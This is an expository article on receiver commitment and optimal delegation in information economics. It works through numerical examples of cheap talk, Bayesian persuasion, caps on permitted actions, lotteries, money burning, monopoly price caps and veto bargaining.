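# Receiver commitment: delegation and decision rules fixed in advance

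## Three games that differ in who is bound

In the economics of information, receiver commitment describes a situation in which one party must make a decision without knowing the facts, a second party knows the facts but wants something slightly different, and the first party commits to how it will decide before hearing from the second. It may commit to a rule for acting on whatever the second party reports, or it may name a set of actions and let the second party choose among them. A legislature does the latter when it sets a range of fines and leaves the exact amount to an agency, and so does a firm that gives a manager a spending limit. Economists have studied such arrangements since the late 1970s, mostly under the name of delegation. The effect of this commitment is easiest to see by comparing it with two related cases, one where neither party commits to anything and one where the informed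 party commits.

When a car owner consults a mechanic, the owner is the *principal*, the uninformed party whose payoff the arrangement should serve, and the mechanic is the *agent*, the informed party. The *state* is how much work the car needs, which the mechanic knows after looking under the bonnet and the owner does not. The *action* is how much work the garage ends up doing. Suppose the mechanic earns by the hour and would also rather replace a part too early than too late. Whatever the state of the car, he then wants a bit more work done than the owner does. The *bias* is this gap between the actions they prefer. Both still want more work done on a car in worse shape, and without that partial agreement the owner would have little reason to ask the mechanic.

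The owner might ask, listen and then decide. In this game, called *cheap talk*, making a report takes no money or effort, nobody can check it, and neither side has made a commitment. (The literature calls an agent who reports but does not act the sender, and the principal who listens the receiver.) With *sender commitment*, the garage would have bound itself, before any car came in, to run a standard diagnostic test and hand over the printout whatever it shows. With *receiver commitment*, here in the form of a cap, the owner would say on dropping off the keys, "do whatever you think it needs, up to £500".

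The numbers below come from a small example used in much of the literature. The state is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The principal wants the action to equal the state. The agent wants it to equal the state plus b, where b is the bias, and both know b. Each loses the square of the distance between the action taken and the action it wanted, so large misses count disproportionately. "Loss" on its own means the principal's loss averaged over all possible states. In what follows, b is 0.1.

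| | First | Then | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | The agent learns the state | The agent sends whatever message it likes | The principal takes the action it now thinks best |
| Sender commitment | The agent fixes, in public, how its reports will depend on the state | The state produces a report according to that rule | The principal takes the action it now thinks best |
| Receiver commitment | The principal fixes, in public, how it will act on reports, or which actions it permits | The agent learns the state, then reports or chooses | The rule, or the agent's choice, settles the action |

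Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of graduate slides from MIT, describes the difference in terms of constraints. In cheap talk, the agent must send the message that is best for itself, given how the principal will react, and the principal must react in the way that is best for itself, given what the message reveals. Receiver commitment removes the second constraint, and sender commitment removes the first. Removing either one makes more outcomes possible.

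### Cheap talk when the bias is 0.1

Suppose the agent tells the truth and the principal believes it. When the state is 0.5, the agent reports 0.5 and gets an action of 0.5. But the agent prefers 0.6 and can get it by reporting 0.6, so it exaggerates. The principal knows the bias and can subtract 0.1 from every report, but then the agent adds 0.2. Under any code that lets the principal work out the exact state, the agent does better by sending the message for a state 0.1 higher, which makes the principal's interpretation of the messages incorrect.

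There is always an equilibrium in which the agent conveys no information, which game theorists call babbling. If the principal ignores everything it hears, the agent has no reason to say anything informative, and if the agent says nothing informative, the principal is right to ignore it. This is an equilibrium because neither party could gain by changing only its own behaviour. The principal then takes the action 0.5 every time, and its loss is 1/12 (about 0.083), the same as if it had no information.

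Vaguer messages do better. Let the agent say only "low" or "high", with a boundary somewhere at x. On hearing "low" the principal knows only that the state lies between 0 and x, and takes the midpoint, x/2. On hearing "high" it takes (1 + x)/2. For the agent to use the two words as intended, it must be indifferent between them exactly at the boundary, so the action it would like there, x + b, has to lie halfway between the two actions on offer:

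x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½ − 2b.

With b at 0.1, the boundary is 0.3 and the two actions are 0.15 and 0.65. The agent then has no reason to lie. If it sees a state of 0.25, it wants an action of 0.35. Saying "low" would lead to an action 0.20 too small and saying "high" to one 0.30 too large, so it truthfully says "low". At 0.35 it wants 0.45, and "high" gives the closer action. With an even split at 0.5, the agent would sometimes lie. The actions would be 0.25 and 0.75, and an agent at 0.45, wanting 0.55, would claim that the state was high because 0.75 is closer. The boundary at 0.3 works because "high" covers so wide a range that the principal's response to it overshoots what a mildly exaggerating agent wants. A lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, which works through the same algebra, describes the agent as trading off the bias of the decision against how informative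 it is.

The principal's expected loss depends on the lengths of the two intervals. Within an interval of length L, the average squared error is L²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability L, so the total loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. This is more than 60% below the loss the principal would have with no information, even though the agent is known to exaggerate and its messages can't be verified.

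The agent cannot use three words at a bias of 0.1. Wolitzky derives the condition that each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it, and three intervals of lengths L, L + 0.4 and L + 0.8 do not fit between 0 and 1. At a bias of 0.05, three intervals do fit, and the loss drops to about 0.016. As b rises to 0.25, the boundary at ½ − 2b falls to zero, and from there on babbling is the only equilibrium.

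These results go back to *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which proved them for a much wider class of preferences. In every equilibrium of its model, the sender in effect reports only which interval the state lies in, and under some further conditions the talk becomes more useful to the receiver as the two parties' preferences get closer. The original proof that such equilibria exist contained incorrect statements, but Kono and Kandori (2021) supplied a correct proof. Economists already had a theory of how people convey information by doing something costly, like getting a degree to show an employer that they are able. But Farrell and Rabin, in their 1996 survey of cheap talk, suspected that most sharing of information does not happen that way. The case of the mechanic and the car owner called for a theory of plain talk.

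The figure of 0.031 is a best case, because babbling is also an equilibrium at any bias and the rules of the game don't prevent it. Crawford and Sobel argued informally that people would settle on the most informative equilibrium, and there is some reason to agree, since both parties prefer it. Wolitzky shows that in this example the agent's average loss is always the principal's plus b². So the agent loses about 0.041 when it can only say "low" or "high", and would lose only 0.010 if the principal could learn the exact state from it. The agent's temptation to exaggerate adds as much to its own loss as to the principal's, so it would give up the freedom to lie if it could.

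### A prosecutor who binds himself

Sender commitment provides such a way, though its best-known example is much less favorable to the receiver. The example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which started the modern literature on the subject. A prosecutor (the sender) wants a judge (the receiver) to convict. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers the two kinds of error equally bad, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both initially believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3.

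Under cheap talk, the prosecutor cannot influence the judge. He wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, so he would always say "guilty" and the judge has no reason to listen. Kamenica and Lin (2025), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, confirm that the judge always acquits. The mechanic was in a better position because what he wanted varied with the state of the car.

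If the prosecutor can commit, he chooses an investigation before he knows whether the defendant is guilty. He decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run, and what to ask the expert witness. The law then obliges him to report the result, whatever it is. A perfectly revealing investigation would lead to convictions for 30% of defendants. He can get more convictions with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so in 3/7 of the cases where the defendant is innocent.

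Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones, and clears the other 40. The judge therefore receives 60 reports of guilt, half of them correct. She is just willing to convict at even odds, so she convicts all 60. She knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and that 70 of the defendants are innocent, and her verdicts are still the best she can give on the evidence. If the prosecutor tried to implicate even slightly more of the innocent, fewer than half of the reports of guilt would be correct, and she would acquit everyone.

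The judge gains nothing from any of this. Had she heard no evidence and acquitted all 100 defendants, she would have been right 70 times. With the investigation she is right about the 40 she acquits and about 30 of the 60 she convicts, which again makes 70. The prosecutor has moved his conviction rate from zero to 60% and kept the whole benefit of the information for himself. (The example has her convict when exactly indifferent, which may look like a cheat, but he could implicate a hair fewer of the innocent and she would then strictly prefer to convict.)

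The prosecutor's commitment stops him from suppressing a result that clears the defendant, which is why the judge can take a report of guilt seriously. It also lets the prosecutor decide in advance how imprecise the evidence will be. Kamenica and Lin note that a sender can never do worse with the power to commit than without it, since he could always commit to whatever he would have said anyway.

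Kamenica and Gentzkow grant that it is a strong assumption that senders can commit, and they list settings where they think it is nearly true. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland*. Medical researchers have to register a trial before they enrol anyone if they want a major journal to consider it. A school can adopt a coarse grading policy and stick to it. But even the courtroom fits imperfectly, because an unexpected witness can come forward with evidence that the prosecutor never chose to generate. Wolitzky calls the assumption often inappropriate. Where it fails, the result is still useful as an upper bound, because no other way of communicating could have won the prosecutor more than his 60%.

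### A principal who binds itself

The simplest commitment a principal can make is *full delegation*, in which the permitted set includes every action and the agent decides. In the numerical example, the agent always chooses the state plus 0.1. This is 0.1 above the principal's ideal action, so the principal's loss is b², or 0.010.

| Arrangement, at a bias of 0.1 | Principal's loss |
|---|---|
| No information | 0.083 |
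| Cheap talk, two intervals | 0.031 |
| Full delegation | 0.010 |

At this bias, the principal's loss is about a third as large when it delegates the decision as when it listens to the agent and then decides itself. A well-chosen cap on the agent's choices lowers the loss a little further. The principal gains more from the agent's information than it loses from the agent's bias, and under delegation the agent uses all of that information because it no longer has anyone to mislead.

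In the general delegation problem, the principal picks a set of permitted actions, and the agent observes the state and takes the permitted action it likes best. The principal looks for the set that serves it best on average. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019), in *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, state the problem in this form and credit the economist Bengt Holmström with starting the literature in 1984. His work began earlier. His Stanford dissertation, *On Incentives and Control in Organizations*, dates from December 1977, according to a footnote in Holmstrom (1979), and his paper on the theory of delegation circulated at Northwestern University in 1980. Crawford and Sobel cite the 1980 version, so they knew of this work on commitment when they studied listening without it. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk call whoever designs the rules the principal, which in a persuasion problem means the party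 who controls the information.

A case with just two permitted actions shows why the principal needs a commitment rather than a habit of deferring to people who know more. Suppose the principal promises to take 0.25 if the agent says "low" and 0.75 if it says "high". The agent will switch words at a state of 0.4, where the action it wants is 0.5, halfway between the two. The principal's loss is about 0.026, less than the 0.031 it gets from cheap talk with the same two words. But once the agent says "low", the principal can infer that the state lies between 0 and 0.4, and it would rather take 0.20 than the promised 0.25. After "high", it would rather take 0.70 than 0.75. An agent who expects these lower actions will switch words at 0.35 instead, which makes the principal want to lower its actions again, to 0.175 and 0.675, and the agent switch earlier still. The adjustments shrink each time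 and converge to a boundary of 0.3, with actions of 0.15 and 0.65 and the cheap-talk loss of 0.031.

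## Why a rule for acting on reports amounts to a set of permitted actions

The principal in the last example promised to take 0.25 on hearing "low" and 0.75 on hearing "high". It could instead have let the agent choose between 0.25 and 0.75. An agent who knows the promise works out which action it prefers and gives the report that produces it, so both arrangements lead to the same action in every state. The same is true of much more complicated rules.

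Suppose the principal publishes a rule that assigns one action to each possible report, whether the reports are numbers, essays or ticked boxes. Call the set of actions that the rule assigns to at least one report the menu. The agent can get any action on the menu by sending a report that leads to it, and can't get any other action. Nobody can check the reports, and sending one doesn't itself affect the agent's payoff, so the agent cares only about the action that follows. It therefore gets its favourite action on the menu, as it would if the principal had let it choose from the menu directly.

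Conversely, the principal can turn a menu into a rule for acting on reports by asking for the state and promising to take whichever item an agent in the reported state would like best. A truthful agent gets its favourite item, and lying can't improve on that because it can only lead to another item on the same menu. Telling the truth is therefore optimal, but only because the rule already gives the agent what it would otherwise exaggerate to get. Economists call the general version of this step the revelation principle. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, use it to set aside longer exchanges of messages and consider only rules under which the agent reports the state once, truthfully.

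Two details need care. An agent who wants 0.6 has no best choice from "anything below 0.5", so the menu has to include its own end points; Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, state the equivalence for closed menus, which do. And when the agent likes two items equally, a rule settles which one it gets and a menu does not. The usual assumption is that the agent then picks the one the principal prefers. (Whether a principal finds a rule and a menu equally easy to stick to is a separate question.)

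### Three reports and three actions

Let the state be 0, 0.5 or 1, each equally likely, and let the bias be 0.3. The obvious rule is to take action 0 on hearing "low", 0.5 on hearing "middle" and 1 on hearing "high". In state 0 the agent wants action 0.3. Saying "low" leads to an action 0.3 too small, while saying "middle" leads to one only 0.2 too large, so the agent says "middle". In state 0.5 it says "high" for the same reason, and it never says "low".

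| State | Action the agent wants | What it takes from 0, 0.5, 1 | What it takes from 0, 0.6, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1 | 1 |

Under the obvious rule, the principal loses about 0.167, the same as if it ignored the agent and always took 0.5. Under the equivalent truthful rule, the principal takes 0.5 when the agent reports "low" and 1 when the agent makes either of the other reports.

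Raising the middle action to 0.6 makes the agent indifferent between 0 and 0.6 in state 0, and between 0.6 and 1 in state 0.5. If it breaks ties in the principal's favour, it reports truthfully in all three states and the loss falls to about 0.003. A principal who doesn't trust the tie-breaking can instead permit 0, 0.61 and 1.02, which makes every preference strict, for a loss of about 0.004. This looks odd as a rule, because the principal answers an honest report of 0.5 with an action it knows is too high. It makes more sense as a menu, because the middle item has to be far enough from 0 that the agent won't take it in the lowest state, and close enough to 1 that the agent will choose it over 1 in the middle state.

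Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, proved that such ties are typical. If there are finitely many states, evenly spaced and equally likely, and the principal gains from offering a choice, the principal's best menu always leaves the agent indifferent between the action it takes and the next one up, unless the agent already takes the highest action on the menu.

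### The shape of a truthful rule

When the state can be any number between 0 and 1, every truthful rule chooses the agent's favourite action over any range of states where the action changes smoothly. Elsewhere the action is constant except for jumps, which can occur only at states where the agent is indifferent between the actions just below and just above the jump. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, credit Melumad and Shibano (1991) with characterising the truthful rules in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, which uses a somewhat richer model where the bias can change with the state.

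The reason is short. Suppose the action rises smoothly with the reported state but stays below what the agent wants. The agent can then report a slightly higher state and get a slightly better action, so it lies. In symbols, let y(r) be the action that follows report r. An agent in state s loses (y(r) − s − b)², and if r = s is to be its best report, the slope of this loss must be zero there:

2 (y(s) − s − b) · y′(s) = 0.

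Either the first bracket is zero and the agent gets its favourite action, or y′(s) is zero and the action doesn't respond to the report. Where the action jumps, if the agent at the boundary strictly preferred the upper action, an agent in a state just below would too, and would misreport.

Take a bias of 0.1 and suppose the principal permits everything from 0.1 to 0.4 and everything from 0.6 to 0.8.

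| State | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | the agent's favourite, rising from 0.1 to 0.4 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | the agent's favourite, rising from 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 0.7 to 1 | 0.8 |

The jump comes at 0.4, where the agent wants 0.5, the middle of the gap. Menus with gaps exist in practice. Anesi and Seidmann give the example of a jury that would rather reach some verdict than none, and so may compromise on manslaughter when the evidence of murder is unclear. Judges rule out this compromise by instructing juries to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence.

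No deterministic rule can make the action equal the state over even a tiny range of states, because the action would then rise with the state without being the agent's favourite. Over such a range, the principal must either let the agent have its favourite action or keep the action fixed. A principal who can commit also never does worse than under cheap talk. The two-word equilibrium, for example, already has the required shape, so the principal can reproduce it by permitting only 0.15 and 0.65.

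### What the argument takes for granted

The argument assumes that the principal cannot charge the agent for actions. If the principal charged 0.2 per unit of action, measured in the same units as the agent's loss, the agent in state s would minimise (a − s − 0.1)² + 0.2a, which is smallest at a = s. The agent would then choose what the principal wants in every state, which no set of permitted actions could achieve. It would still be choosing from a menu, but each item would be an action with a price.

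With a second informed agent there may be no single menu, because what one agent can obtain depends on what the other reports. Suppose two mechanics inspect the car, and the owner promises to do whatever they agree on and something ruinous if they disagree. Neither gains by lying alone, so honesty is an equilibrium in which the owner gets the ideal repair. But if both mechanics share the same bias, agreeing to exaggerate by 0.1 is also an equilibrium, and they would both prefer it. The menu can also vary with the state when evidence is checkable. A mechanic who must produce the worn part before replacing it has options with a worn car that he doesn't have with a sound one.

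The remaining assumption is that each report leads to one definite action. A principal could instead commit to choosing the action at random, with probabilities that depend on the report. The agent would then pick from a menu of lotteries over actions.

### Lotteries and paperwork

With squared losses, the agent's expected loss from a lottery is the squared distance between the average action and its favourite, plus the variance. Variance can therefore replace a payment. Suppose the principal answers a report of r with a lottery whose average is r and whose variance is 0.2r. The agent faces the same calculation as with the money price of 0.2, so it tells the truth, and the average action is exactly right for the principal in every state. But variance hurts both parties, whereas a payment only transfers money between them. The principal's loss equals the variance, which averages 0.1. This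 is ten times its loss under full delegation and more than the 0.083 it would lose with no information.

Smaller amounts of noise don't help the principal either. Goltsman and colleagues proved that when all states are equally likely, the best rule never uses a lottery, whatever the agent's bias. Suppose a rule gives the agent its favourite action up to a cap of 0.9, and the principal lowers the average action by 0.01 in every state below 0.5. The principal gains a little under 0.001 from the lower actions. But to stop the agent from overstating the state, the variance has to rise with the state, reaching 0.01 at a state of 0.5. It can't fall after that, or the agent at 0.5 would claim a slightly higher state to get less noise. The noise therefore continues through all the higher states and lowers the principal's payoff by at least 0.0075 in total, about eight times the gain.

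Kovac and Mylovanov (2006), in *Stochastic Mechanisms in Settings without Monetary Transfers*, extended the result to other distributions of the state, provided that losses are quadratic and a regularity condition holds. For a constant bias, Ball and Gao use a slightly stricter version of this condition, under which the probability density must not fall too steeply as the state rises. At a bias of 0.1, the density may fall by up to about 63% each time the state rises by 0.1. The calculation above suggests that steepness matters because much of the loss from noise comes from the higher states, so noise does little harm if those states are rare enough. Kovac and Mylovanov also constructed an example, outside these conditions, in which random rules bring the outcome arbitrarily close to the principal's ideal.

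Noise is more promising when the agent dislikes it more than the principal does. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) finds that when a principal delegates several decisions at once, lotteries can be strictly best because the principal can put the risk in decisions it cares little about. In *Delegated Stochastic Probing* (2020), where the agent searches among uncertain options and proposes one, offering a menu of lotteries helps the principal significantly in some cases.

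A principal might also draw the menu at random and show it to the agent before the agent chooses. This can help a principal who has no idea how likely each state is and wants to limit its loss in the worst one. It cannot help a principal who knows the probabilities and minimises its average loss, because an average over several menus is never better than the best of them. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a bias of 0.5, where the best fixed menu has a worst-case loss of 1/4. If the principal instead imposes the action 1/4 with probability 1/3, and otherwise permits any action from 1/2 to 1, the worst-case loss falls to 3/16. Mixing helps because the imposed action does badly when the state is high, while the interval does badly when it is low.

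Procedures that waste the agent's time are another substitute for money. If a larger repair meant more forms to fill in, at a cost to the mechanic of 0.2 per unit of work, he would choose the repair the owner wants. Unlike noise, the forms don't harm the owner directly, but the owner may have to compensate the mechanic for them so that he still takes the job. Economists call such waste money burning. *Money burning in the theory of delegation* (Amador and Bagwell, 2020) gives conditions under which the best arrangement includes it. Ambrus and Egorov (2017) found in *Delegation and nonmonetary incentives* that it can be worthwhile even when the principal could pay the agent according to the action it takes, provided the payments are limited. Their leading example is bureaucratic procedure at work. Waste can also be useful when the principal can check the facts afterwards. In *Optimality Of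 Non-Competitive Allocation Rules* (2013), the best way to allocate something without payments is partly random and may require applicants to do burdensome, useless work first.

### Vetoes, advice and full delegation

A principal that grants a permitted set gives up the right to refuse anything in it. If it keeps a veto, it will infer what it can about the state from the agent's proposal and block the proposal whenever it prefers the status quo. The agent then has to guess what the principal will conclude. Kartik and colleagues study a veto held by the informed party. For example, a US president may spend any amount up to a spending bill's limit or reject the bill. The status quo is therefore in every permitted set, whether or not Congress wants it there.

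Advice leaves the principal free to choose any action. Goltsman and colleagues compare an arbitrator, whose ruling binds the principal, with a mediator, who hears the agent's report and can only recommend an action. The mediator's recommendation has to be what the principal would choose anyway, given what the recommendation reveals. At a bias of 0.1, the best mediator reduces the principal's loss to 0.030, barely below the 0.031 of the two-word equilibrium and three times the loss under full delegation. The best mediator also has to add noise, for example by sometimes replacing the agent's message with a random one, while the best arbitrator never does. A principal who knows that the message may be garbled reacts to it less strongly, which makes it easier to get an informative report from the agent.

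A permitted set can have limits and still amount to full delegation. (Kartik and colleagues use "full delegation" more narrowly, for a menu that runs from the status quo to the proposer's ideal.) In the numerical example, the agent has a bias of 0.1 and never wants an action outside the range from 0.1 to 1.1, so permitting only that range has the same effect as permitting every action. A cap of 1.2 would also change nothing. A limit affects the outcome only if it rules out an action that the agent would have chosen in some state.

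## How to choose the permitted set

At a bias of 0.1, a cap affects the agent's choices only if it is below 1.1. Lowering it from 1.1 to 1 can only help the principal, who never wants an action above 1. Lowering it below 1 has a drawback, because in the highest states it keeps the agent from choosing an action as high as the principal would like.

### The best cap

Let c be the cap. The agent takes its favourite action, s + b, in every state s up to c − b, and takes c in all higher states. In the lower range the principal loses b², as it would under full delegation. In the upper range it loses (c − s)². Adding these up over all the states gives

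loss = b²(c − b) + ⅓ [b³ + (1 − c)³].

The slope of this expression in c is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b. The loss at that cap is b² − (4/3)b³. At a bias of 0.1, the best cap is 0.9 and the loss is about 0.0087, compared with 0.010 under full delegation.

With a cap of 0.9, the agent takes 0.9 in every state from 0.8 to 1. Raising the cap slightly would help the principal in states above 0.9, where the action is too low. It would hurt in states between 0.8 and 0.9, where the action is already too high and the agent would raise it further. The two ranges are equally long, so the effects cancel. So 0.9 is the action the principal would choose if it knew only that the state was high enough for the cap to bind. Ball and Gao give the same rule for a much wider class of problems, in which the states need not be equally likely and the bias may change with the state.

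A cap can easily be too tight. At 0.8 the principal's loss is back to 0.010, and any lower cap is worse than none.

| Bias | Best cap | Share of states in which the agent gets its favourite | Loss with the best cap | Loss under full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.0023 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 80% | 0.0087 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 60% | 0.029 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 40% | 0.054 | 0.090 |
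| 0.4 | 0.6 | 20% | 0.075 | 0.160 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 0.083 | 0.250 |

The cap makes little difference when the bias is small and a large one when it is big. From a bias of about 0.29, full delegation is worse than ignoring the agent (a loss of 0.083), but delegation with a cap stays worthwhile up to 0.5. At that point the cap equals the lowest action the agent would ever want, so the agent takes 0.5 whatever the state. For any larger bias the principal can do no better than to fix the action at 0.5 itself. (All of this supposes that the principal knows b. If it doesn't, it has to set the cap some other way.)

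### Removing actions from the middle

A cap removes actions only from the top, and removing some from the middle as well can make the principal worse off. Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the principal removes everything between 0.4 and 0.6, as in an earlier example. In states from 0.3 to 0.4 the agent drops to 0.4, which is closer to what the principal wants, and in states from 0.4 to 0.5 it jumps to 0.6, which is further away. The action is still 0.1 too high on average, but the error now varies between 0 and 0.2. Because losses are squared, this variation raises the average loss in those states from 0.010 to about 0.013.

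The calculation changes if lower states are more common than higher ones, because then the agent drops to the lower action more often than it jumps to the higher one. Write f(s) for the probability density of the state, and suppose that it falls at a proportional rate k. For a narrow gap of width g, the extra variation costs the principal g²/12 per affected state, and the lower average error saves it b·k·g²/12. The gap pays only if b·k is greater than 1. So the principal has no reason to open a gap anywhere if, in every state,

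f′(s)/f(s) > −1/b.

This same condition made lotteries useless to the principal. It allows the density to fall by at most 22% for each rise of 0.1 in the state when the bias is 0.4, compared with 63% when the bias is 0.1, so a strongly biased agent is more likely to face a gap in the permitted set. Holmström proved that an interval is best when all states are equally likely. Martimort and Semenov (2006) then gave a sufficient condition for other distributions, a step Ball and Gao credit to them.

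Gaps also help when the agent responds too little to the state. Suppose the principal still wants the action to equal the state, but the agent wants 0.4 + 0.2s, so its preferred action ranges only from 0.4 to 0.6. The two agree on average, but the principal's loss under full delegation is 0.053. If the principal permits only 0.25 and 0.75, the agent has to act more boldly than it would like. It switches from one action to the other at a state of 0.5, where the principal would want it to, and the loss falls to 0.021.

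Melumad and Shibano found when this becomes worthwhile. When all states are equally likely and both parties' favourite actions rise linearly with the state, an interval is best if the agent's favourite moves more than half as fast as the principal's, and a set of just two isolated actions is best if it moves less than half as fast. Some real agencies face a similar two-way choice. Anesi and Seidmann cite the political scientist Sean Gailmard's observation that the US Federal Trade Commission, like other agencies, can typically only decide for or against.

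In *Optimal delegation* (2008), Alonso and Matouschek give a test that covers both cases when losses are quadratic. It uses what they call the backward bias. To calculate this for a given state, they subtract the principal's average ideal action over all lower states from the agent's favourite action in that state, then multiply the result by the probability of those lower states. If the backward bias rises more and more steeply as the state rises, the best permitted set has no gaps. This condition reduces to the condition on the density above when the agent's bias is constant, and to the rule about moving half as fast when all states are equally likely. They also show that an interval is best when the two parties' preferences are close enough.

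Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, give conditions under which an interval is best for a much larger class of preferences than quadratic ones. An interval is best if the principal would gain neither from removing actions inside it nor from adding an action beyond either end. They apply this to trade agreements. Members of the World Trade Organization mostly negotiate ceilings on their tariffs, and many then charge less than the ceiling. In the model, the principal's payoff is the joint welfare of the two trading governments, and the agent is the importing government. The state is how hard the importer's domestic industry lobbies for protection, which only the importer will learn. A tariff does the same harm abroad however strong the lobbying is. A ceiling is then the best agreement if strong pressure is at least as likely as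 weak pressure and the importer's payoff is at most twice as curved as the joint one. Governments under heavy pressure charge the ceiling, and the rest charge less.

Gaps also appear for other reasons, such as to make an agent gather information before it acts. He and colleagues find one in the best random menu for a principal who has no idea how likely each state is. At a bias of 0.5, the agent may always take a default action of about 0.41 and may never take anything between that and 0.59. Sometimes it may also choose from a range with random limits above the gap. The worst-case loss is about 0.17, slightly less than the 3/16 from the simpler random menu in the previous section. In the lowest state the agent would prefer 0.5, and the gap keeps it from choosing an action above the default. At a bias of 0.1, randomness barely helps, and the principal does about as well by delegating fully.

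### A price cap for a monopolist

A regulator who wants low prices must still let the firm cover its costs, and often only the firm knows what those are. Economists first studied this problem by assuming that the regulator could pay the firm or charge it. Alonso and Matouschek pointed out that the law often forbids such payments, which leaves the regulator to choose which prices to permit.

In the version that Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk analyse, customers buy 1 − x units at a price of x, and each unit costs the firm an amount between 0 and 1 that only the firm knows. The cost is the state and the price is the action. A firm with cost γ earns (x − γ)(1 − x), which is highest at a price of (1 + γ)/2. The regulator gives equal weight to profit and to customers' gains, so it wants the price to equal the cost. The firm's bias is larger when its cost is lower. At a cost of 0.2 it wants to charge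 0.6, a gap of 0.4, and at a cost of 0.8 it wants to charge 0.9, a gap of 0.1.

When the cost rises by 0.1, the regulator's ideal price rises by 0.1 and the firm's by 0.05, exactly half as much. At this ratio, Melumad and Shibano's rule switches from an interval to two isolated actions. If all costs are equally likely, every cap from 0.5 to 1 gives the same expected surplus (profit plus customers' gains), so the regulator gains nothing by setting one. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk instead assume that the distribution of costs has a single peak, and prove that a price cap is then the best rule.

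Suppose the density peaks at a cost of 0.5 and falls in a straight line to zero at 0 and at 1.

| Rule | Expected surplus |
|---|---|
| No cap | 0.109 |
| Cap of 0.5, and the firm must sell | 0.125 |
| Cap of 0.5, and the firm may close | 0.104 |
| Cap of 0.63, and the firm may close | 0.113 |

If the regulator can force the firm to sell, the best cap is 0.5. No firm wants to charge less than that, so the cap in effect fixes the price, and a firm with a cost above 0.5 loses money on every unit. Alonso and Matouschek's solution also makes high-cost firms sell at a loss, because they left out the firm's option to close.

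If the firm may close, it does so half the time under a cap of 0.5, and the expected surplus is lower than with no regulation. The best cap is now about 0.63. Under this cap, the firm charges less than the cap 13% of the time, when its cost is below 0.26. It charges the cap 59% of the time and closes the remaining 28%. The expected surplus is only 3% higher than with no cap, whereas a regulator who could force the firm to sell would raise it by 14%.

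Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk prove that the best cap is always higher when the firm may close. Lowering the cap a little drives out a firm whose cost was just below it, and customers lose everything they would have gained from that firm. If the firm had to stay open, it would only sell at a price somewhat further from its cost. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, give conditions under which the best cap is high enough to keep every firm in business, but show that excluding high-cost firms can still be best when those conditions fail. Wei and Zou (2025), in *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy*, study a regulator who may tax the firm but not subsidise it. They find simple conditions under which the regulator should leave prices below some benchmark untaxed and tax higher prices at increasing rates, which may become prohibitive.

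### Offers to someone who can refuse

The firm has some bargaining power because it can close, even though the regulator writes the rules. Kartik and colleagues study a case in which the informed party gets discretion only because it can refuse, since it knows nothing that the principal would want to act on.

Suppose Congress wants to spend $1 billion on a new programme, and spending stays at zero if the president vetoes the bill. Congress doesn't know the president's preferred amount, but considers every value between zero and $1 billion equally likely. Congress's loss is the square of the shortfall from $1 billion, measured in billions of dollars. The president signs a bill if it allows some amount that is closer to the preferred amount than zero is.

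| Bill | Chance of a veto | Congress's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $1 billion | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Exactly $667 million | 1/3 | 0.41 |
| Any amount up to $1 billion | 0 | 0.33 |

The second bill is the best one that names a single spending figure. The third does better, and Kartik and colleagues prove that no alternative, including a menu of lotteries, can beat it. Although Congress moves first and can commit to any menu, its best choice is to let the president spend whatever amount the president prefers. If Congress had known that amount, it could have written a bill that the president would be barely willing to sign, and its loss would have been 0.17. Congress would use the president's information only for bargaining.

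Removing amounts from the middle of the menu would again push some presidents down to the lower end of the gap and others up to the higher end. This time the upward moves help Congress, because it wants more spending than the president does. A gap therefore lowers average spending, which hurts Congress, if lower preferred amounts are more common. Even if they are not, the extra variation hurts Congress because its loss is squared. Full delegation is best if the density of preferred amounts does not rise between zero and Congress's ideal, or if Congress is sufficiently risk-averse.

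If Congress's loss were instead simply the size of the shortfall, and the president were more likely to prefer higher amounts than lower ones, Congress would do best to pass a bill for exactly $1 billion and accept the risk of a veto. If the president probably wanted either very little or nearly the full amount, the best menu for the same kind of loss would have a gap in the middle.

### Closer interests and wider discretion

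In the table of caps at the start of this section, the agent's discretion grows as its bias shrinks. Holmström proved a general version of this result for a principal who can offer only intervals. Ball and Gao also find that the best cap falls if the bias increases in every state.

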